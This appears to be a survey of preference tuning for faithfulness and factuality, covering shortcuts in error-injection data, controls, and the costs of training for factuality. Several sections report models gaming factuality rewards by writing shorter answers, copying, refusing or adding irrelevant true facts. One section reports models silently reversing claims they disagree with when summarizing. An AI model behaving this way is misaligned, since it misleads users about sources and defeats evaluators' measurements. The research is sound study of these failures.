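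The choice between the document and memory may also be too narrow. A better answer to the *Silmarillion* question would be "This passage names Hikaru Nakamura, but J.R.R. Tolkien wrote the book." It reports the document faithfully and warns the reader. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 often gave both the document's claim and the answer it remembered. Their reward penalizes such an answer because it contains the original name, and the main ConFiQA score does not count it as faithful. Developers could instead train the model to prefer it over both an answer that ignores the passage and one that repeats it without comment.

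## Do the gains come from grounding or from recognizing the edit?

The gains probably come from both grounding and recognizing the edit, but the main preference-tuning studies don't test how much each contributes. For example, if the rejected summaries are both false and long, the model can lower its loss by learning to avoid falsehood, length, or both. Most of the direct evidence about such shortcuts comes from detectors and metrics, and some of it dates from 2022 and 2023.

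### Clues that give an edit away

A reader can often pick out a corrupted text without opening the article. These hand-written pairs show four clues:

| Clue | Correct text | Corrupted text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2019 | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2018. |
| Writer's style | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | In a landmark moment for global health, the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2018. |
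| Local incoherence | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | The FDA approved the first Ebola Guinea in 2019. |
| Implausible fact | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 1819. |

The clearest documented case of a surface cue is answer length in HaluEval, a benchmark that includes false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) found that the false answers in HaluEval's question-answering set averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers had fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the false ones did. A rule that accepts answers under 25 characters and rejects the rest would be right 92.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two, without using the question or any source. Friel and Sanyal, who work for Galileo, a company that sells hallucination detection,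 left HaluEval out of their own benchmark because success of this kind would not transfer to natural errors.

A detector that relies on length raises false alarms on long correct answers. A generator that learned the same shortcut would write shorter answers. Its error count might then fall even if it used the source no better than before, because a short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

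When a person wrote the chosen text and a language model rewrote the rejected one, a model can learn to tell them apart by style. Lakara and colleagues suspected this when heavy rewriting worked worse than light rewriting in TrueBrief. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) uses a blank-filling system designed to avoid such differences. It extracts phrases about who did what from the article and its summary, shuffles them, and blanks out part of the summary. A small language model, T5, learns to fill the blanks to restore the original summary. To create errors, *Falsesum* removes the correct phrases from those extracted, so T5 has to use something else. In one example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

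T5 learned to write from human summaries, so its errors should resemble them in length, vocabulary and style. Utama and colleagues report that the corrupted summaries are hard to distinguish from human-written ones. Still, T5 wrote part of every corrupted summary and none of the correct ones, so a classifier might find traces of T5's writing that a human reader misses. A source-blind baseline, which sees only the summary, tests for this.

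Incoherent text helped automatic metrics on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings for consistency with the article. Some of the summarizers were very weak, and one summary contains the words "the is the of the new japan pro wrestling organization". Friel and Sanyal scored each summary by its probability under an ordinary language model given the article. These scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, about the same as the 0.43 for their own detection method. Friel and Sanyal attribute this success to the garbled text. On four harder datasets with answers from newer models, a metric that works in much the same way had an average ROC AUC of 0.52, close to guessing.

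Friel and Sanyal also noticed that some of the correct texts in a biography dataset were memorized Wikipedia pages. A model tends to assign memorized text a very high probability, so it can rank the original above an altered copy without checking any facts. This could also happen in preference training if the chosen texts are published summaries that the model saw in pretraining.

A model can use knowledge of the world to reject an implausible fact, such as an approval date of 1819, without checking the article. This is a legitimate skill if the goal is factuality, but it is a shortcut if the goal is faithfulness, because a model that learns to prefer plausible dates will also prefer them when the article gives a surprising one.

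### Copying is not checking

Some shortcuts use the source, so a source-blind baseline can't reveal them. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) studied copying by measuring density, the average length of the passages a summary takes word for word from the article. A summary made of long quotations is usually faithful, but density can't be used to tell which of two equally dense summaries contains an error.

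The researchers used human ratings of 16 summarizers on CNN/DailyMail. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE, a verifier by Goyal and Durrett that checks the grammatical links between words, correlated at 0.38 with the ratings and 0.76 with density. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

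Durmus and colleagues then tested how often each metric identified the more faithful of two summarizers. They repeated the test on a subset that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and that copied relatively little:

| Metric | All summarizers | Faithful summarizers that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC with a different base model, Electra | 77.9% | 27.7% |
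| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Verifier trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The learned metrics seemed accurate when the summarizers differed greatly in how much they copied, but did worse than guessing when the summarizers copied similar amounts. The subset is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but every metric in the table lost at least 26 points.

The last row shows a partial remedy. The verifier, also based on Electra, has a second output that predicts density from the same internal representation. Reversing the gradient from that output during training pushes the verifier towards features that do not reveal density. This made it the best metric in both tests, but researchers must know the shortcut in advance to use the method.

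Preference tuning can encourage copying too. SCOPE's summaries of XSum articles tended to quote the article. Such a summarizer is grounded, but it may have learned only to quote, not to judge whether the article supports a claim worded differently.

### Ranking a pair, detecting an error and writing fewer errors

A model ranks a pair correctly if it scores the correct text higher than the corrupted copy. To detect errors in new text, its scores must also be comparable across articles, and BARTScore's scores were not comparable in the BUMP tests. To write fewer errors, a model must give less total probability to the wrong texts it could produce, including many that are not in any training pair.

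An invented example shows how ranking can improve while writing gets worse. The numbers are the total probabilities of each kind of summary for one article, assuming for simplicity that there is a single correct summary:

| Summary | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The corrupted one used in training | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| All other wrong summaries | 0.70 | 0.899 |

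Training takes the correct summary from twice as likely as the corrupted one to 100 times as likely. This increases the DPO margin by $\log 50$, or about 3.9, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.52. But the model now writes a wrong summary 90% of the time, up from 80%. Likelihood displacement can cause this.

Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, measured both ranking and writing, in a study of physical reasoning. A model sees a picture of a physical scene with a question. It writes a trace that describes the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer. Each rejected trace differs from a valid one by one injected error, such as a reversed force or a wrong unit. DPO on these pairs changed Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, as follows:

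| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, types of injected error not seen in training | 58% | 79% |
| Traces with a valid description of the change | 30% | 41% |
| Correct answers | 42% | 44% |
| Correct answers that came with an invalid trace | 42% | 25% |

Here the model improved at both ranking and writing traces, but by different amounts. After training, it ranked 79% of the pairs correctly, but 59% of its own traces lacked a valid description of the change. The last two rows imply that the share of outputs with both a correct answer and a valid trace rose from about 24% to 33%. An automatic verifier graded the traces, and its labels for descriptions of the change had an F1 score of 0.78 against human labels.

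Ranking can also reduce errors without changing the model that writes the traces. Bourigault had the untrained model write eight traces per question and used a separate learned ranker to choose one. This lowered the share of correct answers that had invalid traces from 42% to 30%.

### Transfer to natural errors

If a model has learned only to recognize the signs of one injection method, its accuracy should drop on errors from other sources. Bourigault found a moderate drop. The trained model correctly ranked 84% of pairs for the error types it had trained on, 79% for new types of injected error, and 71% for natural errors, which came from the untrained model's own invalid traces.

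Bourigault concludes that the model learned something about physical consistency beyond the traces of the injection method. The 71% supports this less than it seems to, because the 58% starting point is for injected errors and the comparison gives no figure for natural errors before training. If the untrained model already ranked, say, 68% of the natural errors correctly, training added almost nothing. The study's verifier also checks equations for "perturbation markers", which suggests that some injected errors left a recognizable trace.

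*HalluPeer* provides the missing comparison for detectors of errors in peer reviews. Its detectors, trained on errors injected by Qwen3-32B, stayed accurate on errors injected by other models. For whole reviews from one conference, the main detector's F1 score was 89.8% on Qwen's errors, 87.8% on Mistral-Small-3.1's and 91.7% on Llama-3.3-70B's. But the other two models received the same instructions as Qwen, and the error-free reviews were entirely human-written, so a detector could still succeed by detecting that a language model had rewritten a sentence.

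The test on authentic reviews removes this clue, because the reviewers made those errors themselves. These are the results for 20 reviews with errors and 1,141 without:

| Model | Reviews with errors flagged | Error-free reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 14 of 20 | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
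| Qwen3-32B, after training | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 20 of 20 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

A detector that recognized only machine editing would flag reviews with and without errors at the same rate. The trained Qwen3-32B flagged all the reviews with errors and fewer than a quarter of the others, so it was responding to the errors themselves. But only 20 reviews had errors, so its true detection rate could be as low as about 83%.

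Qwen3-32B found 19 of the 20 errors without training, so the perfect score overstates how much training helped. Training raised the average of its accuracy on reviews with errors and its accuracy on reviews without them from 83% to 89%. On injected errors from the same conference, training raised its accuracy from 63% to 86%. Part of that larger gain may come from recognizing the edits.

The way the dataset was built makes this more likely. The model that injects the errors is given the review sentence but not the paper, and a later check tests only whether the sentence's meaning has changed. Some of the new claims may therefore be true, or impossible to check against the paper. A detector can match the label on those examples only by recognizing the edit or by guessing. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained on injected errors, missed three real errors but raised only three false alarms,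 far fewer than the trained Qwen3-32B.

Natural errors don't prevent shortcuts either. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. One of them, ReDeEP, estimates how much the model draws on the source and how much on its stored knowledge. The researchers tested it on RAGTruth's natural errors.

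RAGTruth combines three tasks, and annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2's descriptions of structured data, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that labels every description of structured data as hallucinated, and everything else as correct, had a ROC AUC of 0.71. Two versions of ReDeEP scored only slightly higher, at 0.73 and 0.75. On each task separately, the 0.73 version scored 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions of structured data, which is worse than guessing. Most of its overall score therefore appears to come from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do from activations because only the structured data task has prompts in JSON, and a simple classifier identified those prompts perfectly.

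Dubanowska and colleagues also trained or tuned several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, with these ROC AUC scores for Llama 2:

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA, a neural network on activations | 0.75 | 0.55 |

None of the detectors did much better than guessing on the new dataset. In other work, negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. Injection rules that add "not" to a sentence are therefore risky, because a detector may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of error.

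### Controls that would separate the explanations

Imagine two summarizers that each rank 95% of injected-error pairs correctly. Summarizer A has mostly learned traces of the edit, and summarizer B has mostly learned to use the article. Six controls would tell them apart. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Control | Summarizer A | Summarizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Source-blind baseline: accuracy on the training pairs | 92% | 54% |
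| Sham edits: preference for the original over a harmless rewrite | 90% | 53% |
| Unseen error generator: pairs ranked correctly | 68% | 92% |
| Natural errors: pairs ranked correctly | 56% | 83% |
| Changed source: preference reverses when the article does | 6% | 85% |
| Human count: unsupported claims per 100 summaries, before and after training | 40 → 38 | 40 → 26 |

The source-blind baseline measures how well a classifier can tell the correct summaries in the training data from the edited ones without seeing the source article. A score of 92% means that the edits are usually recognizable from the summaries alone, though the summarizer may not have learned to rely on this. A score near 50% rules out only the clues that this classifier could find, so researchers should use a strong classifier and test it on new articles.

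A sham edit rewrites the correct text in the same way as a real edit but adds no error. Sham edits are even more informative in training than in testing. Suppose a summarizer makes 40 unsupported claims per 100 summaries before training, 26 after training with real errors in the rejected texts, and 33 after the same training with sham edits instead. Half of the improvement would then not come from the injected errors.

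Detecting that difference takes a fairly large test. If errors occur independently, the gap between 33 and 26 errors per 100 summaries is 1.8 standard errors with 400 summaries per model and 2.9 with 1,000. Developers can also reduce the problem at the source by having the same language model rewrite the chosen text, so both texts carry the same traces of rewriting.

Tests with an unseen generator or natural errors need a score from before training, because without one the result is hard to interpret, as with Bourigault's 71%. The unseen generator should also follow different instructions from the generator used in training, since two models given the same instructions may produce errors of the same form.

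Changing the source while keeping the texts fixed is the most direct test of grounding. It extends the idea behind counterfactual documents and Chang and colleagues' removal of arguments from the source. Let $a$ and $b$ be two summaries, $x$ an article that supports $a$, and $x'$ an altered article that supports $b$. The effect of the article on the model's preference is

$$G = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x')}$$

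If the model ignores the article, the two terms are equal and $G$ is zero, no matter how strongly the model prefers $a$ for its length, style or plausibility.

Suppose $a$ is "The FDA approved the vaccine" and $b$ is "The FDA rejected the vaccine". If the log-ratio is 5 with the original article and 1 with the altered one, $G$ is 4, so the article affects the model's preference. But the model still prefers $a$ after reading that the FDA rejected the vaccine, so researchers should report how often the preference reverses as well as the size of $G$.

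Copying can interfere with this test too, because the altered article usually contains the word that the summary needs. One solution is two articles that use the same words in different roles. In one, the FDA approved the vaccine and the European regulator rejected it. In the other, their decisions are swapped. Both articles contain "approved" and "rejected", so matching single words is no longer enough.

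Only the human count directly measures whether the summarizer writes fewer errors. Annotators should not know which model wrote each summary, and they should also count supported claims so that a model can't score better just by writing less.

### What the preference-tuning studies tested

The table compares the four main studies of preference tuning on injected errors. A dash means that the main experiments include no such test.

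| Control | SYNFAC-EDIT | SCOPE | TrueBrief | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-blind baseline | – | – | – | No source document |
| Sham edits | – | Partial: rejected texts with little added noise | – | – |
| Unseen error generator | – | – | – | Partial: TruthfulQA's false answers |
| Natural errors | In new summaries | In new outputs | In new summaries | In new answers |
| Same text, changed source | – | – | – | No source document |
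| Human judgment of new outputs | Preferences between summaries | Comparisons of faithfulness on one task | – | Sample used to check the automatic judge |

All four studies graded text that the trained models wrote, so the gains are not limited to ranking injected errors better. Automatic judges did most of the grading, and Chaduvula and colleagues used the same judge that had labelled their training data. Human evaluators compared or rated outputs but did not count errors.

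SCOPE's experiments with the mixing weight $\alpha$ come closest to testing a sham edit. At very low $\alpha$, a person wrote the chosen text and a model wrote the rejected one, but the method added few errors. If the difference between human and machine style had caused SCOPE's gains, training on these pairs should also have improved faithfulness, but faithfulness fell. This is evidence against the idea that style alone explains the gains, but the test is confounded because the correct texts also lose probability at low $\alpha$.

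Context-DPO offers stronger evidence of grounding because its gains came from training on chosen and rejected answers in the same style. However, copying could explain much of the improvement on single-hop questions.

The best evidence from human error counts comes from Adams and colleagues, who found that chemists counted fewer errors per abstract after contrastive training. But the study had no run on sham edits, so the cause remains uncertain. A source-blind baseline would be the easiest control to add to any of these summarization studies, since it requires only a classifier and the pairs the researchers already have.

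## What does training for factual accuracy cost?

Training for factual accuracy can make a model's answers shorter, less relevant or more evasive, and these changes often account for part of the improvement in its accuracy score. How much answer quality drops depends mainly on what the training rewards, and some methods avoid most of the drop. Most of the experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

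### How a shorter answer scores higher

Suppose a model writes a biography with 24 claims, 18 of them correct. After training, it writes nine claims, eight of them correct. Its precision, the share of claims that are correct, has risen from 75% to 89%, but the biography now has ten fewer correct claims as well as five fewer false ones.

One way to measure the loss is to report recall alongside precision, where recall is the number of correct claims divided by a target number. With a target of 20, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.40, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall falls from 0.82 to 0.55. The target is somewhat arbitrary, though, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that a different target could change the harmonic mean by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Reporting the numbers of correct and false claims is clearer.

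Preference pairs can unintentionally train a model to give short answers. Leaving out a false claim makes an answer more precise, so chosen answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model trained with DPO can learn this difference and make all its answers much shorter.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

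Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before giving long factual answers. Llama 4 wrote about 7,000 training questions. The 8B model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 of these questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They measured precision with VeriScore, which extracts checkable claims and searches the web for evidence.

The DPO baseline used the other 4,000 questions, again with ten answers each. For each question, the researchers kept the pair with the largest difference in precision, if it was greater than 0.1 and the chosen answer's length was within 10% of the rejected one's. This gave 3,700 pairs.

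Their main method is online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training. It writes four answers to each question, and those with an above-average reward become more likely. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. $J$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance.

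For the two biographies above, the precision term is $18/25 = 0.72$ for the long one and $8/10 = 0.80$ for the short one. Even with the detail term at $\lambda = 0.1$, the short biography still scores slightly higher, 1.020 to 1.014. But if the judge prefers only the long biography to the untrained model's answer, then with $\mu = 0.1$ and no detail term, the long biography scores 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the short one.

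The table shows averages over six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
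| Online, precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

DPO was almost as precise as the most preferred online version. Its answers also contained more correct claims than before training, which suggests that the length condition worked. Yet GPT-4o usually chose the untrained model's answers over DPO's. The reward for precision and detail produced the most precise answers, but they were also the least preferred.

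Irrelevant facts explain at least part of this. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Every correct fact raises the score, including the many that don't answer the question.

GPT-4o and VeriScore did all the grading, with no human check. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with a tenth of the published training. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer, so the full gains may require the full training. They also found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the biographies and other long answers from four of the five methods they tested. The fifth method's answers were usually too short to contain any. Filtering out these claims lowered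 the other four methods' precision on general instructions by 11 to 15 points, although a human check suggested that the filter removed too many.

The same study casts doubt on FLAME's claim to improve accuracy without making answers less helpful. The reproduced model was even more accurate on biographies than the published one, but a judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained without the factual measures only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the published results. The researchers had to replace the original judge and some unreleased reward models, which may account for part of the difference. Earlier experiments showed smaller signs of the same tradeoff. Adams and colleagues' more faithful abstracts were slightly less relevant, and F-DPO's answers seemed shorter and more cautious.

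Rewarding completeness alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to cover every point on a grading rubric wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or incorrect content. On one set of medical questions, a judge preferred these answers over the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time.

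### A reward for answers without any errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Extra true claims can't raise this reward, so it doesn't encourage the model to add irrelevant ones. But each claim is another chance to lose the reward. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with eight claims earns the reward 43% of the time, and one with 18 claims only 15% of the time. The main protection against very short answers is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In experiments where that penalty was too weak, the model wrote overly short, uninformative answers.

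With a suitable penalty, the method worked well on Qwen3-8B. The ten ability tests cover knowledge, reasoning and coding, and include AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general instructions.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
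| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward removed the most errors without lowering the average ability score. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The researchers stopped training if the score on any ability test fell by more than 10%, so these scores partly reflect that rule.

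After training, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

### Copying, emptiness and refusal

A model that answers from documents can raise its score in other ways. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support. They tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, where exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the response.

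| Training | Supported sentences | Words | Copied text | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Online | 98.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Online, with a drift penalty | 92.3% | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Online, with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 56 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Every method raised the share of supported sentences but left out some of the expected answers. Penalizing copying led the model to refuse most questions and write more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Copying increased with DPO even when the chosen and rejected answers contained nearly equal amounts of copied text.

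Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding individual sentences. A sentence earns a reward only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds something relevant to the question. Across five sets of questions, this training raised the number of supported, uncopied sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote per answer from 2.2 to 3.0, and the share of its uncopied sentences that were unsupported fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. On ASQA, exact match stayed at 44.9%. When people checked answers by Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8% after the training. One remaining drawback is that the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer.

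### Losing true statements

Training for faithfulness can also remove true details that the article does not support. Cao, Dong and Cheung found that about half of the unsupported names, dates and numbers in XSum summaries were true.

Cao, Dong and Cheung argue that some of the true additions help readers, such as the title and first name of "Mr Juncker". Their training method is designed to keep these additions. A classifier labels the names and numbers in the reference summaries, and only those labeled false receive a negative reward.

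Whether to remove true additions depends on what the summary is for. A summary of a patient's notes should not mention a drug that the notes omit, because a doctor may need to know exactly what the notes contain. The same applies to a summary of legal testimony or a study's findings. Additions from memory can also be out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that added "European Commission President" to his name in a summary of a 2021 article would be wrong.

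Background details can make a news summary easier for general readers to follow. The model could mark these details as background, and a verifier could check them.

Verifiers can also push a model to drop true statements, because they often treat missing evidence as a sign of error. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

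### Correction, deletion and abstention

Suppose a summarizer writes that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2018, but the article gives 2019. Training could lead the model to correct the error by writing 2019, to delete it by leaving out the date, or to abstain by saying that it does not know the year. Abstaining would be right if the article gave no date, but here it withholds an available answer.

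Precision barely distinguishes these outcomes. The table returns to the biography with 18 correct claims and six false ones:

| Change after training | Correct claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects five errors | 23 | 1 | 96% |
| Deletes five errors | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Deletes five errors and ten correct claims | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Declines to write the biography | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

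Researchers have to decide how to score answers that make no claims, and the choice can greatly change a model's measured precision. Amatya and colleagues trained one model that often answered general instructions with a single word. Its precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when the researchers left them out.

A model could correct five errors and delete five true claims without changing its total number of correct claims. An evaluator can detect this by matching claims in the model's answers to the same prompt from before and after training. For each false claim in the old answer, the evaluator records whether the new answer corrects it, repeats it, replaces it with another error, omits it or admits uncertainty. For each correct claim, the evaluator records whether the new answer keeps it.

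Short questions make abstention easier to measure. These are the results per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published percentages:

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-8B before training | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| PopQA, after the binary reward | 180 | 268 | 552 |
| SimpleQA, Llama-3.1-8B before training | 34 | 154 | 812 |
| SimpleQA, after FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 |
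| SimpleQA, after the precision and relevance reward (short training run) | 52 | 534 | 414 |

The binary reward led to 24 fewer correct answers and 444 fewer wrong ones, which is a good tradeoff for most uses. FLAME also reduced both, but by much less. The last model guessed far more often, giving 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones.

Requiring a model to answer every question can show whether a model that abstains has lost knowledge. When Chen, Asai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards, so it had kept its knowledge but become more selective about which questions it answered. When a model answers from documents, evaluators should report its refusals separately for questions that the documents answer and questions that they do not.

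### When other preference training makes summaries less faithful

Preference training for other goals can also reduce faithfulness. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that each present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The text of each pair matches, except that one version makes a claim that models tend to accept and the other makes an opposing claim. The faithfulness gap is the difference in how often a model summarizes each version faithfully. An accurate summary followed by an open disclaimer counts as faithful.

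The gap grew most at the DPO stage in all four models whose training stages the researchers could compare:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The errors also became harder to notice. On safety-related topics such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of opposing documents for which Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Larger commercial models are also less faithful to documents they disagree with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others, though on safety-related topics it often refused openly.

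The researchers also tracked the preference for faithful summaries within OLMo-3 7B. They sampled 128 summaries per document from the final model, labelled each as faithful or unfaithful, and scored the same summaries with the model from each training stage:

$$s_t(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\bigl[\log P_t(y \mid x) - \log P_t(y)\bigr]$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the model at stage $t$ assigns, $x$ is the document, and $|y|$ is the length of summary $y$. Subtracting the second term prevents a summary from scoring well just because it is plausible without the document. The preference rate is the share of comparisons in which a faithful summary outscores an unfaithful one for the same document.

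This rate stayed above 50% at every stage. On safety-related documents, it dropped sharply at DPO and recovered only partly afterwards. On other documents, it barely fell at DPO and ended higher than in the original pretrained model.

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference data explain the drop. Annotators or models that choose the more harmless response may reject an accurate summary of a harmful claim, and DPO then makes such summaries less likely. To test this, the researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter models with and without safety data. Removing those data reduced the gap on safety-related topics after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points. Safety data contribute, but most of the gap has other causes or comes from safety examples that the filter missed. The experiment also can't show whether DPO itself causes the gap, because another method might produce the same gap from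 the same pairs.

The drop is limited to safety when measured by preference rate, but not when measured by what the models write. After DPO, Tulu-3 8B's gap on factual and mathematical claims also rose, from 6.1 to 21.0 points.

### Mixing factual-error pairs with other preferences

Combining factual-error pairs with safety pairs may train a model in contradictory ways. Suppose an article claims that a vaccine causes infertility. In a factual-error pair, the preferred summary would be "The article claims that the vaccine causes infertility". In a safety pair, that same summary might be rejected in favor of a refusal or a summary that corrects the claim without saying so. Adding factual-error pairs based on ordinary news would not resolve the conflict, because ordinary news articles rarely contain claims that the model has learned to resist.

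As with the *Silmarillion* passage, a chosen summary that reports the claim and then corrects it separately could satisfy both goals. Training should not teach the model that such corrections are errors. When Zahraei and colleagues instructed Gemma-3 12B to add no knowledge or opinion, it stopped adding disclaimers, and its faithfulness on social topics fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

The researchers also replaced Tulu-3 8B's usual DPO data with 1,119 pairs that favored faithful summaries of opposing documents. The gap was 10.7 points with the new pairs and 21.6 with the usual data. But the fine-tuned model that both versions started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under the same conditions, so the new pairs mainly avoided damage that the usual data caused. The experiment did not mix the two kinds of data or measure safety and general ability afterwards.

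Leaving out general preference data can also do harm. FLAME's answers were less helpful when it was trained on factual pairs alone. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign without its general-domain data, its combined score for precision and recall fell by 2.6 points, whereas the published version, which used those data, had gained 24.8. Mixing general and factual data is probably still better, but developers should remove pairs in which the rejected answer accurately reports its source. After the last training stage, they should also test faithfulness on documents whose claims the model tends to contradict.
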